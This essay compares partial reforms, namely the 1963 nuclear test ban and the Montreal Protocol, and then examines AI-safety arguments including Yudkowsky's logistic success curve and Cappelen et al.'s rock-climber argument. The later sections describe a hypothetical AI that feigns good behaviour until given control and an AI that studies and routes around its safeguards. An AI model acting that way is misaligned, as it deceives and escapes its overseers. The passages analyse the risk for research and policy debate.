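Kennedy wanted the ban not only to reduce fallout but also to be a first step towards nuclear disarmament. The historian Paul Boyer was scathing about its record on disarmament. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, studied why Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963. *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that he called underground testing the treaty's "gaping loophole" and noted that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The yearly figures confirm this, with 229 American explosions in 1964–1968 against 153 in 1959–1963. But the earlier period includes most of the testing moratorium. In 1962 alone the United States set off 96, and it never again exceeded 56 in a year. The treaty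 left a large and steady testing programme in place, but the figures don't show that it made testing more frequent than it would have been without a treaty.

The treaty may also have relieved the public pressure that had produced it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited campaigners, including Women Strike for Peace, for the president's support of the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues in Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern. He still calls the treaty a turning point in world history.

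In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner also attributes the movement's decline to exhaustion after a decade of campaigning, better relations with the Soviet Union, and the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. Boyer adds that the New Left regarded the older anti-nuclear groups as stodgy. Since the treaty came only two years before the American escalation in Vietnam, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The treaty probably contributed to the decline, because fallout from atmospheric tests had reached people's own children through milk, and the underground tests that continued in Nevada did not affect them in this way.

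The American and Soviet governments helped to hide the fallout that continued after the treaty. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles, which officials called venting. In December 1970 an American test named Baneberry sent a cloud 8,000 feet up, and Canada detected particles from it. The two governments were best placed to report such leaks, but they had a shared interest in keeping quiet. The National Security Archive (2013) published documents in which an American official refers to a "gentlemen's agreement" with Moscow against publicising these incidents. One American motive was to avoid encouraging opposition to nuclear testing in general.

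Progress towards a full ban was slow. In 1974 Nixon signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit the size of underground tests, but senior Pentagon officials continued to oppose anything stronger. According to the National Security Archive, nobody made a serious attempt at a comprehensive treaty until Carter became president in 1977, and that attempt failed. The 1963 treaty could be amended, and in January 1991 its parties met to consider making it a comprehensive ban. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain were opposed.

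Governments signed a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, reviewed in October 2025, lists nine states whose missing ratifications still kept the treaty from entering into force, and notes that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The norm against testing has nonetheless mostly held, since the tally shows no test after 1998 by any country except North Korea.

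None of this makes the partial treaty a mistake. Talks on a full ban had already collapsed over inspections by the spring of 1963, so *r*₀ was low. By the inequality above, ending most fallout immediately was worthwhile even if it made the larger aim considerably harder to reach. The case against accepting the treaty assumes that several more years of fallout would have forced the two sides to agree on inspections. That is possible, but the fallout would have done harm in the meantime.

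### The Montreal Protocol

The first partial measure against ozone loss also stalled. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, the use most visible to consumers. World production of the two main CFCs dipped, then climbed again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

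In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which set modest limits. Industrialised countries would freeze their use of five CFCs, then halve it by the end of the century. They would also freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Later calculations showed that under those limits alone, ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising.

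The parties then tightened the treaty repeatedly. The dates below are for industrialised countries, and developing countries generally had longer.

| Meeting | Change |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs cut by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998; halons frozen from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons phased out by 2000; two solvents added; fund for developing countries created |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out moved to 1996 and halons to 1994; HCFCs, a weaker group of substitutes, added |
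| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, phased out by 2005 |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out brought forward |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, cut by about 85% by 2036 |

Countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. According to the 2022 scientific assessment for the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

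Several provisions made this easier. The protocol requires expert panels to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years, so the parties regularly revisited whether the cuts were enough. If the parties can't reach consensus on cutting a listed chemical faster, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds all of them without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical is slower, because each country has to ratify the amendment.

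The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop trading controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and markets. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund, agreed in 1990, to cover the cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. France and China had faced no comparable pressure or inducement to join the test ban.

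Industry's interests changed as well. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. It accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, and in March 1988, after a scientific panel found ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Once DuPont was investing in substitutes, a faster phase-out meant a larger market for them, and an international rule kept rivals from undercutting the company with CFCs.

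In 1987 nobody had a substitute for every use of CFCs, and some early substitutes caused problems of their own. Governments began phasing out CFCs without knowing how they would finish, but they knew what they had to reduce and could measure it in tonnes, which made it much easier to see how much remained.

### Experiments on crowding out and radical flanks

The history of the test ban can't show how much a small measure weakens support for a large one, because no one can observe what would have happened without the 1963 treaty. Experiments can compare support for a large measure with and without a small one, but they can measure only opinions.

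*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were asked whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a "green nudge", a rule that would enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants could choose both policies, yet support for the tax fell when the nudge was available. The researchers think the nudge offered false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax, the effect disappeared without reducing support for the nudge.

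Seth Werfel (2017) found a similar effect from people's own good deeds in survey experiments with more than 14,000 participants in Japan. After the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government had asked households to save electricity, and Werfel had a random group of respondents fill out a checklist of what they had done. They were then less likely than the other respondents to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among those who had done more. Since the checklist only reminded people of what they had already done, the experiment measures the effect of thinking about past effort, which is not quite the same as the effect of making it.

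Other results point the other way. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) reported that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour rarely hinders support for climate policy and can boost it. In a 2019 meta-analysis of studies on whether one green action leads to another, Alexander Maki and colleagues found a small positive effect on what people said they intended to do, and effects near zero on their behaviour and their support for policies. In an experiment with real money and more than 650 German participants, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Although the proposal might have seemed an easy way out, those participants bought more carbon offsets than the others.

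Crowding out happens, but not always. It seems most likely when people overestimate what the small measure achieves, and in the Hagmann experiments accurate information helped to remove it. This evidence also consists of single survey answers. No survey experiment can measure the larger and different effect of a campaign losing its members for ten years.

The reverse worry is that people who demand the whole reform will reduce support for people who ask for only part of it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group in the same movement. The moderate group was identical in every version, while the second group had either a moderate or a radical agenda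 and used either moderate or radical tactics, such as damaging property.

Radical tactics by the second group raised support for the moderate group by making it look less extreme in comparison, but a radical agenda did not have this effect. This counts against the hope that asking for the whole reform will, by itself, make half of it look reasonable, though it also gives some reassurance that asking doesn't hurt.

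In a field study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. This is a correlation from one week of protest, and greater support for a moderate organisation does not show that a moderate law will pass, let alone a second, stronger one.

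### What separates measures that lead on from measures that stall

Gorz's first question does not distinguish the two treaties, because both state a larger aim. The preamble of the 1963 treaty seeks an end to all nuclear test explosions "for all time", and the preamble of the Montreal Protocol names the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as its ultimate objective. Stating the aim was easy in both cases. His second question favors the test ban, although the protocol came closer to its larger aim. Mass campaigning contributed more to the test ban than to the protocol, which was mostly the work of diplomats, scientists and eventually manufacturers.

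The third question is more useful. After 1963 the weapons laboratories could still legally test underground, and they had staff and budgets that depended on doing so, while the campaigners had lost the grievance that brought them members. After 1987 some of the most powerful companies in the field stood to gain from stricter rules. Further progress depended on which side was stronger when the next step came up, however the first one had been won.

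Luxemburg's question about the collar also applies here. Every tonne of CFCs does the same kind of harm, so cutting half and then the other half removes the cause of the damage. Moving nuclear tests underground removed the fallout but left weapons development almost untouched. Because the test ban solved the related problem of fallout, it was easy to mistake for a partial solution to the arms race.

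The other differences were in the treaties' design. The protocol required its parties to review the remaining damage every four years, whereas the tests still allowed under the test ban were out of sight, and two governments kept quiet about the leaks. No single country could block a vote to tighten the protocol, but tightening the test ban required the consent of the three countries with the most to lose. Only the protocol penalized countries that did not join.

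Two cases can't show which of these features matters most, and the problems were different. Refrigerants have substitutes, and no government thought its survival depended on them. Perhaps any treaty on testing would have stalled during the Cold War. But an easy problem did not guarantee progress, since the American ban on spray cans concerned the same chemicals and had no successor for nine years. It took the Antarctic discovery to bring the issue back to governments' attention, and the protocol's reviews then kept it there.

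Supporters of a measure can check for most of these features before it is adopted by asking who would have to agree to the next step, who would lose money or influence from that step, and who will publish figures on the remaining harm. If the answers suggest that the next step is unlikely, the measure may still be worth having for its immediate benefit, as the test ban was, but its supporters should not also credit it with a larger reform that it does little to bring about.

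## Small improvements at poor odds: Yudkowsky's drone company

Some partial measures lack the large immediate benefit that the test ban had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, that a project can become several times more likely to succeed and still be almost certain to fail. The dialogue is about computer security, but readers took it as a parable about AI, and Yudkowsky later applied the same reasoning to humanity's survival.

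### Advice for Mr Topaz

Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones", which would fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods. The company's head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a prototype and a few customers. When Amber worries that someone might trick the drones into handing over money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips.

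Coral thinks tips are useless here. Every part of the system that an attacker can reach, and every part those parts interact with, has to withstand attack, so nobody can add security at the end. She expects a secure version to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, and Topaz won't accept anything that slows him down. An outside adviser would have to win an argument with him over every precaution.

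Amber pleads that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable. Coral answers that effort doesn't add percentage points like that. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might make success five times as likely and bring the odds down to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would think differently about a project with a 15% chance, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

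### The logistic success curve

If *p* is the probability of success, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*). A 15% chance means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Coral's claim is that a given piece of work multiplies these odds by some factor. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so it is convenient to use the log odds:

*x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A fivefold improvement adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to *x* wherever a project starts. Turning the formula around gives the probability:

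*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

This is the logistic curve, a stretched S that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Its slope, the gain in probability per unit of *x*, is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is largest at *p* = ½, where it equals ¼, and is only about one in a million when *p* is one in a million. The table shows what multiplying the odds by five does from different starting points.

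| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

The same improvement achieves about 80,000 times as much at 15% as at one in a million.

If humanity's chance of survival were one in a million, multiplying the odds by five would still save about 32,000 lives in expectation. Coral's argument is therefore about triage. A doctor in an emergency may leave a dying patient because the time would save someone else. Similarly, the curve gives a reason to abandon Topaz only if Amber's time and money would do more good elsewhere, for instance at a drone company whose founder understands security.

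### Dying with dignity

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's prospects were much like the drone company's. In a post that year, he wrote that survival was no longer a realistic goal and that people should try to help humanity "die with dignity" instead. Some readers wondered whether he was joking because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, but he had said much the same at other times. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, whether it raises the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million or from 50% to 67%.

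The proposal was partly about motivation. People who look only at the final outcome may despair, or talk themselves into a scheme that can't work. Log odds let them see progress even when success is very unlikely. Yudkowsky expected research into how models work to produce, at best, a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to ignore, but he still thought it more dignified to fail after such a warning than without one. His practical reason was that if he turned out to be wrong about something fundamental, people who had kept improving the odds would be best placed to take advantage of it, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

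Readers soon objected that maximising log odds is the wrong goal if the aim is survival. Suppose one policy gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second gives a 0.55% chance overall, so it is the better choice for survival. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising dignity would choose the first. They might even avoid finding out how bad the situation is, because at low odds that information lowers average log odds even when it leaves the overall chance unchanged.

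Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a short-term guide for people at the bottom of the curve, and that the long-term aim is still to raise the probability of survival. He compared this to gambling, where someone who expects to make many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because a loss would leave them nothing to bet with.

This reply works if more improvements will follow. If the odds start at a million to one against, six fivefold improvements raise the chance of success to only 1.5%. A seventh raises it to 7%, an eighth to 28% and a ninth to 66%. The ninth adds 38 percentage points, but the others matter just as much, since removing any one of the nine would bring the chance back down to 28%. So the value of the first depends on whether the other eight follow, and advice to Topaz is nearly worthless because nobody is going to make those other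 eight improvements.

However, someone who confidently expects all nine improvements shouldn't say that the chance of success is one in a million, because that is the chance if nobody does anything more.

### Is humanity at the bottom of the curve?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, thinks humanity can succeed without much competence. (His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.) In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he scored humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10 but put the chance of things going well at roughly 50%, even if the recklessness continues.

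Karnofsky expects that the first AI systems of about human ability may be somewhat misaligned but won't all seek power. Fairly simple precautions might then be enough to get useful work out of them. A few months of this work could amount to millions of person-years of research on alignment and risk before much more powerful systems arrive. Not every company would have to be careful, because if most of the world's AI systems were working in humanity's interest, they could help detect and counter the rest.

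In February 2026, defending Anthropic's revised safety policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he generally looks for ways to reduce risk "on the margin". He said he did not model the situation with a logistic success curve on which the world must adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster. He is mainly rejecting the assumption that the odds of success start out very low. Someone who accepts the curve but puts the chance of success at 50% is on its steepest part, where small improvements help most. Yudkowsky would agree with this, since he says he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely.

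They therefore disagree about small measures largely because they disagree about how likely humanity is to survive without them, and Yudkowsky's colleagues did not all share his estimate. Five researchers at his institute, surveyed about a year before his post, gave chances of failure ranging from 66% to 98%. Multiplying the odds of success by five would raise the chance of success by 38 percentage points on the most optimistic estimate and by 7 on the most pessimistic. The sample is tiny, but none of the five put humanity anywhere near the drone company's position.

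Karnofsky's hopeful story depends on the early systems doing honest work and on people being able to tell that they are. He also says in the interview that an AI that wanted power could behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. If the early systems did that, the extra research would come from the systems it was meant to make safe.

Carlsmith doesn't need to choose between the two starting points, because he spreads his probability over many possible levels of difficulty. The competence he wants to raise at the margin is mainly three abilities. Safety progress extends the range of AI systems a developer can build safely, risk evaluation shows how far that range reaches, and capability restraint keeps the developer inside it. He compares them to a lamp that melts toxic slime in a dark cave, a torch for seeing the slime, and the willingness to wait until it has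 melted. As with the nine improvements, the value of one ability depends on the others, so better risk evaluation does little for a developer who won't show restraint.

### When the starting point is uncertain

Suppose someone is 90% sure that humanity's chance is one in a million, but gives a 10% credence to a better case in which it is 15%. A measure that multiplies the odds by five in either case has an average gain, in percentage points, of

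0.1 × 31.9 + 0.9 × 0.0004 ≈ 3.2.

Almost all of this comes from the case the person thinks unlikely. The first section's safeguard lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, from 6% to 5.9%. The person needs only a 0.3% credence in the better case to expect the same reduction from the fivefold measure. So poor odds are a weak argument against incremental measures unless one is extremely confident that the odds are that poor.

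This argument resembles one that Coral ridicules. Amber suggests that since she can't win if Coral is right, she should assume Coral is wrong. Coral answers that a person might get away with this once in a lifetime, but that people who do it repeatedly end up planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. The calculation above differs because it weights the better case at 10%. Amber would weight it at 100% and expect a gain of 31.9 points, which is ten times too high. After two such assumptions, each 10% likely, she would overestimate by a factor of a hundred.

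The two methods often recommend the same measure, but they can disagree about how much harm to accept for it. Amber would go ahead with a measure whose side effects were as bad as a 5-point loss in the chance of survival, but someone using the average would not. Harm in the better case also matters. Coral remarks that a rushed launch could cut Topaz's chances by a factor of ten, from 0.0% to 0.0%. If the chances were 15%, the same mistake would lower them by 13.5 points.

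Jeffrey Ladish tried to keep the hope in Amber's attitude without the self-deception. His reply to the 2022 post, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win the game and play as if they might come, rather than try to lose by less. Ladish thinks this is Yudkowsky's strategy with a less depressing name. He warns against betting on one unlikely scheme and says people may have to spend most of their time looking for real ways to win.

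Commenters answered that card players know what is in the deck, whereas in life a desperate plan that looks like the only hope may ruin better chances that its author hasn't noticed. They added that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem. Ladish accepted the concern but thought too few people were trying to make good plans at all. The commenters' point seems more important than Ladish's for anyone considering a drastic step, but it applies less to ordinary research or better testing, which seldom rule out other plans.

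Uncertainty also helps the case for ambitious strategies. If a worldwide halt to AI development made no difference in the 15% case but had a 5% chance of saving humanity in the hopeless one, it would add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percentage points on average, more than the 3.2 from the fivefold measure. If both required the same resources, the halt would be the better choice whenever its chance of success in the hopeless case was above about 3.5%. The result depends on how likely the hopeless case is. If the credences were reversed, the fivefold measure would add almost 29 points and the halt only half a point.

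### Evidence about where the world stands

Coral places the drone company on the curve by looking at the people in charge. Topaz has no security plan, gets annoyed when someone suggests that things could go wrong, and worries mainly about competitors. An AI company can be judged similarly, by whether it has said what safety work must be finished before each stage and whether its safety staff can stop a launch. Topaz would never have agreed to Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. By Coral's rule, though, six extra weeks are enough only for a project that would otherwise take twelve weeks or less, and she calls her rule very optimistic.

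Test results are a second kind of evidence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post based on its author's intuitions, describes models as becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, better scores don't show that the world is moving up the curve. In Carlsmith's terms, the range of systems that developers can build safely may be growing, but more slowly than the capabilities of the systems they actually build.

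A test result is good evidence of our starting point only if it is much more likely at one starting point than at another. Good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence, since Karnofsky's patient AI would behave well too. In a harder test, one team would train a deceptive model and another team, who don't know what is wrong with it, would try to find the deception. Suppose the second team had a 50% chance of succeeding repeatedly, with models more capable than the people checking them, in the 15% case and a 5% chance in the hopeless one. Repeated success would then raise the credence in the better case from 10% to about 53%, and the average gain from the fivefold measure from 3.2 points to about 17. These figures are invented, but they show why a test can be valuable even if it makes no model safer, because it helps people decide which kind of measure to work on.

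### Does safety work multiply the odds?

Coral says only that success often follows a logistic curve, and she gives no data. Her assumption makes most sense when many things all have to go right. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with a one-in-four chance of being secure, and an attacker needs only one weak part. The chance that the whole system is secure is (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Making one part perfectly secure raises that chance to about four in a million, which is still negligible.

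Other safety measures work as separate barriers, any one of which can prevent the disaster. A barrier that stops one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen raises a one-in-a-million chance of success to about 10%. It raises a 15% chance to 23.5%, a gain of only 8.5 points. Such a measure helps most when the odds are worst, the opposite of what the logistic curve implies for the drone company.

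Which picture fits AI depends largely on whether something is searching for gaps in the safeguards. Karnofsky compares imperfect safety measures to a bednet with holes, which may still prevent malaria. But unlike a mosquito, a highly capable AI with bad aims might study its safeguards and go around each one. Safeguards should therefore work better against accidents, careless users and systems of modest ability than against the superintelligent agents that worry Yudkowsky most.

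A company that starts with poor odds can also improve them by much more than a few tips would. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* described a large medical-equipment company that became reasonably good at security. The company put one of its own developers in charge and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences, and after some years he could tell which outside experts were competent. This is one person's anecdote, and the company had years to learn from failures it could survive.

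Coral herself suggests how a company like Topaz's could get that time. She asks whether each day's trading puts only a limited part of the company's money at risk, whether it could repay every customer for a day's losses, and whether anyone checks paper receipts daily so that a theft would be discovered quickly. The answer is no. These precautions wouldn't make a break-in less likely, so they don't count on a curve that sorts drones only into secure and insecure. But they would let the company cover the losses from a break-in and notice it quickly, and Topaz could adopt them without first becoming a security expert.

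## Safety that postpones failure: the rock climber argument

The precautions that Coral suggests to Topaz would limit what a thief could take in a day. Suppose his company instead bought a lock that kept thieves out for ten years, grew rich in that time, and then lost everything in one night. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that AI safety work could have this effect on a much larger scale. They assume that AI threatens human survival. They present their argument as a puzzle in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

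In the example, you are watching a climber start up a cliff that you are certain she can't finish. Four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her get higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. A fall now will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so you should not give her the chalk.

### From the cliff to AI

The AI version has four premises, in which a "failure" is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

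1. Certain failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

According to the comparison premise, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. According to the getting-worse premise, this makes the expected state of the world worse. Common decency then requires us not to provide these measures. These steps don't rely on the premise that AI is certain to fail, but that premise makes the others believable. If AI might never fail, a safety measure could delay some failures, prevent others, and leave the world better off.

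The argument holds despite some uncertainty because its premises are about averages. There may be spikes and pillows below the cliff, and a lucky climber could survive a high fall. It is still right to withhold the chalk if high falls are worse on average.

The argument doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make future scalpels more dangerous, and locking a front door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues think AI is different because safety lets the AI itself keep growing more powerful.

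### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists deny that failure is certain, and to support that view they have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Expecting fewer disasters isn't enough, because the next disaster would then come later, when AI is more powerful.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt this partly because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, which limits how reliable it can be. They call this bottlenecking. Another reason is a "perfection barrier", meaning that greater precision can be disproportionately hard to achieve. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, whereas an AI can do great damage without any precision. Even if AI helps to protect us, its power to harm would grow at the same time, and chance fluctuations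 would sometimes put harm ahead. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, Luthor needs to get ahead only once to do great damage, and the damage will be worse the later this happens.

These are good reasons to think that AI will eventually fail if it becomes more powerful without limit, but weaker reasons to think that it will fail whatever people do. A commenter on LessWrong, in a thread titled *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objected that the paper overlooks the main measure Yudkowsky and others argue for, which is to stop building more powerful systems, just as the climber could come down. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they criticize safety work done while AI keeps becoming more powerful, and they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

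Mitigators accept that AI will fail but try to reduce the harm, as a net would for a falling climber. The replies to optimism apply here too, and Cappelen and colleagues add that undoing damage is harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling it would take very precise work, and some damage, such as death, can't be undone at all.

They also think mitigation can backfire even if it leaves the average date of failure unchanged. Suppose that damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, so a certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If a measure makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average damage rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125. The measure would then reduce average damage only if it also made failure more than a fifth less harmful. Many mitigation measures could plausibly do this, and Cappelen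 and colleagues describe one that might. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a fall from higher up might do less harm.

Holists consider more than the first failure. Some think people will learn from it, and others think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the second group that an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus, so no one knows whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

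A third group of holists has a better case. In their example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI is less predictable. The destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. Preventing small accidents might also make AI look safe, attract more money and bring the final catastrophe forward.

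### The weakest premise

The village example is more damaging than this reply suggests. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but the example undermines the getting-worse premise, which uses the first failure to judge the whole outcome. That seems reasonable in the climber's case because broken bones end her climb. But an early AI disaster might not prevent a later, larger one, in which case the world would suffer both.

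Suppose that without a safety measure, AI is certain to fail now, at a cost of 10. With the measure, it fails later with probability *q*, at a cost of 100. If the early failure would end the danger, the measure pays only when

100*q* < 10,

or when *q* is below 10%. If the measure also halves the later damage, it pays when 50*q* < 10, or when *q* is below 20%. So the argument doesn't depend on certain failure. Even a 15% chance of the later failure would make the first measure harmful.

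Now let *r* be the probability that the later failure happens even after the early one. The measure pays when

100*q* < 10 + 100*r*.

If *r* is 30%, the threshold for *q* rises from 10% to 40%. If the measure also halves the later damage, the threshold rises from 20% to 80%. If the early failure doesn't change the chance of the later one, *r* equals *q* and the measure is always worth taking, because it avoids the early loss of 10.

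The result therefore depends on how likely an early disaster is to stop the climb. Suppose the later failure has a 60% chance of happening, the measure doesn't change that, and an early disaster would lead to a permanent halt with probability *h*. Then *r* = 0.6(1 − *h*), and the measure is harmful if *h* is above one in six. The threshold falls as the later failure gets worse. If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the later one kills all eight billion, the threshold is about two in a million. The early deaths then barely affect the result, and a measure passes only if it leaves a lower risk of extinction than the disaster would have.

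The premise that failures get worse the longer they are postponed is the argument's weakest as stated. A repaired version is still troubling, though, because it requires only a small chance that a disaster would make people take AI risk seriously.

### Letting accidents happen

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses that chance directly, and published replies have focused more on this companion paper than on the climber. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, summarise it as arguing that preventing accidents may keep the public complacent and make a ban on advanced AI research less likely, so it might be better to allow accidents and use them to campaign for a ban.

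Sterri and Skjelbred also want a lasting ban, but they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a policy that may never come and may not be needed. This objection also applies to the common-decency premise, which judges actions only by their expected outcomes. Someone who withholds a safeguard so that the deaths will frighten everyone else is using the victims, even if the expected benefits outweigh the harms.

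Sterri and Skjelbred also have practical doubts about relying on an accident to build support for a ban. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and a very large one may come too late. There may be no warning at all if the most dangerous systems act like Karnofsky's patient AI. Campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to convince people that they cared about it. Sterri and Skjelbred would prefer to use anger about jobs lost to automation to build support. They admit that this is ethically dubious too, since it may mean letting job losses happen quickly.

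Nobody has a good estimate of *h*. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 LessWrong post, pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok's "MechaHitler" incident. But that incident killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how governments would react to 10,000 deaths. The discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica did revive stalled efforts to limit CFCs. After an AI disaster, governments might halt development or rush to build defensive systems before their rivals did.

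None of this justifies allowing early accidents. Campaigners can argue for a halt without waiting for a disaster. A safeguard that lowers *q* also has a clear benefit, while the political effect of a disaster is uncertain.

### How far safety invites risk

The comparison premise assumes, in part, that people who feel safer will go further. Economists and psychologists call this risk compensation and have studied it mostly on roads.

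Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) started the modern debate. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the legally required safety devices in cars. Peltzman estimated that offsetting effects, including riskier driving, had cancelled virtually all of this gain. His time-series data suggested that the devices had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths.

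Later studies have mostly found less compensation. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant support for the idea that belts encourage careless driving. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of cyclists. Eighteen found no evidence that helmet use is associated with riskier riding, three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

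Anti-lock brakes are a less reassuring case. During a trial in the 1980s, a Munich taxi fleet had 747 accidents. Taxis with the new brakes crashed slightly more often than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Better brakes are more like chalk than a helmet, because they also let a driver go faster and brake later, while a helmet helps only in a crash.

If a device cuts the danger of each trip by 20%, people would have to behave 25% more dangerously to cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and more dangerously than that for the device to do harm. Estimates in the road studies range from almost no compensation to roughly full compensation, so they give little support to a general claim that safety measures backfire.

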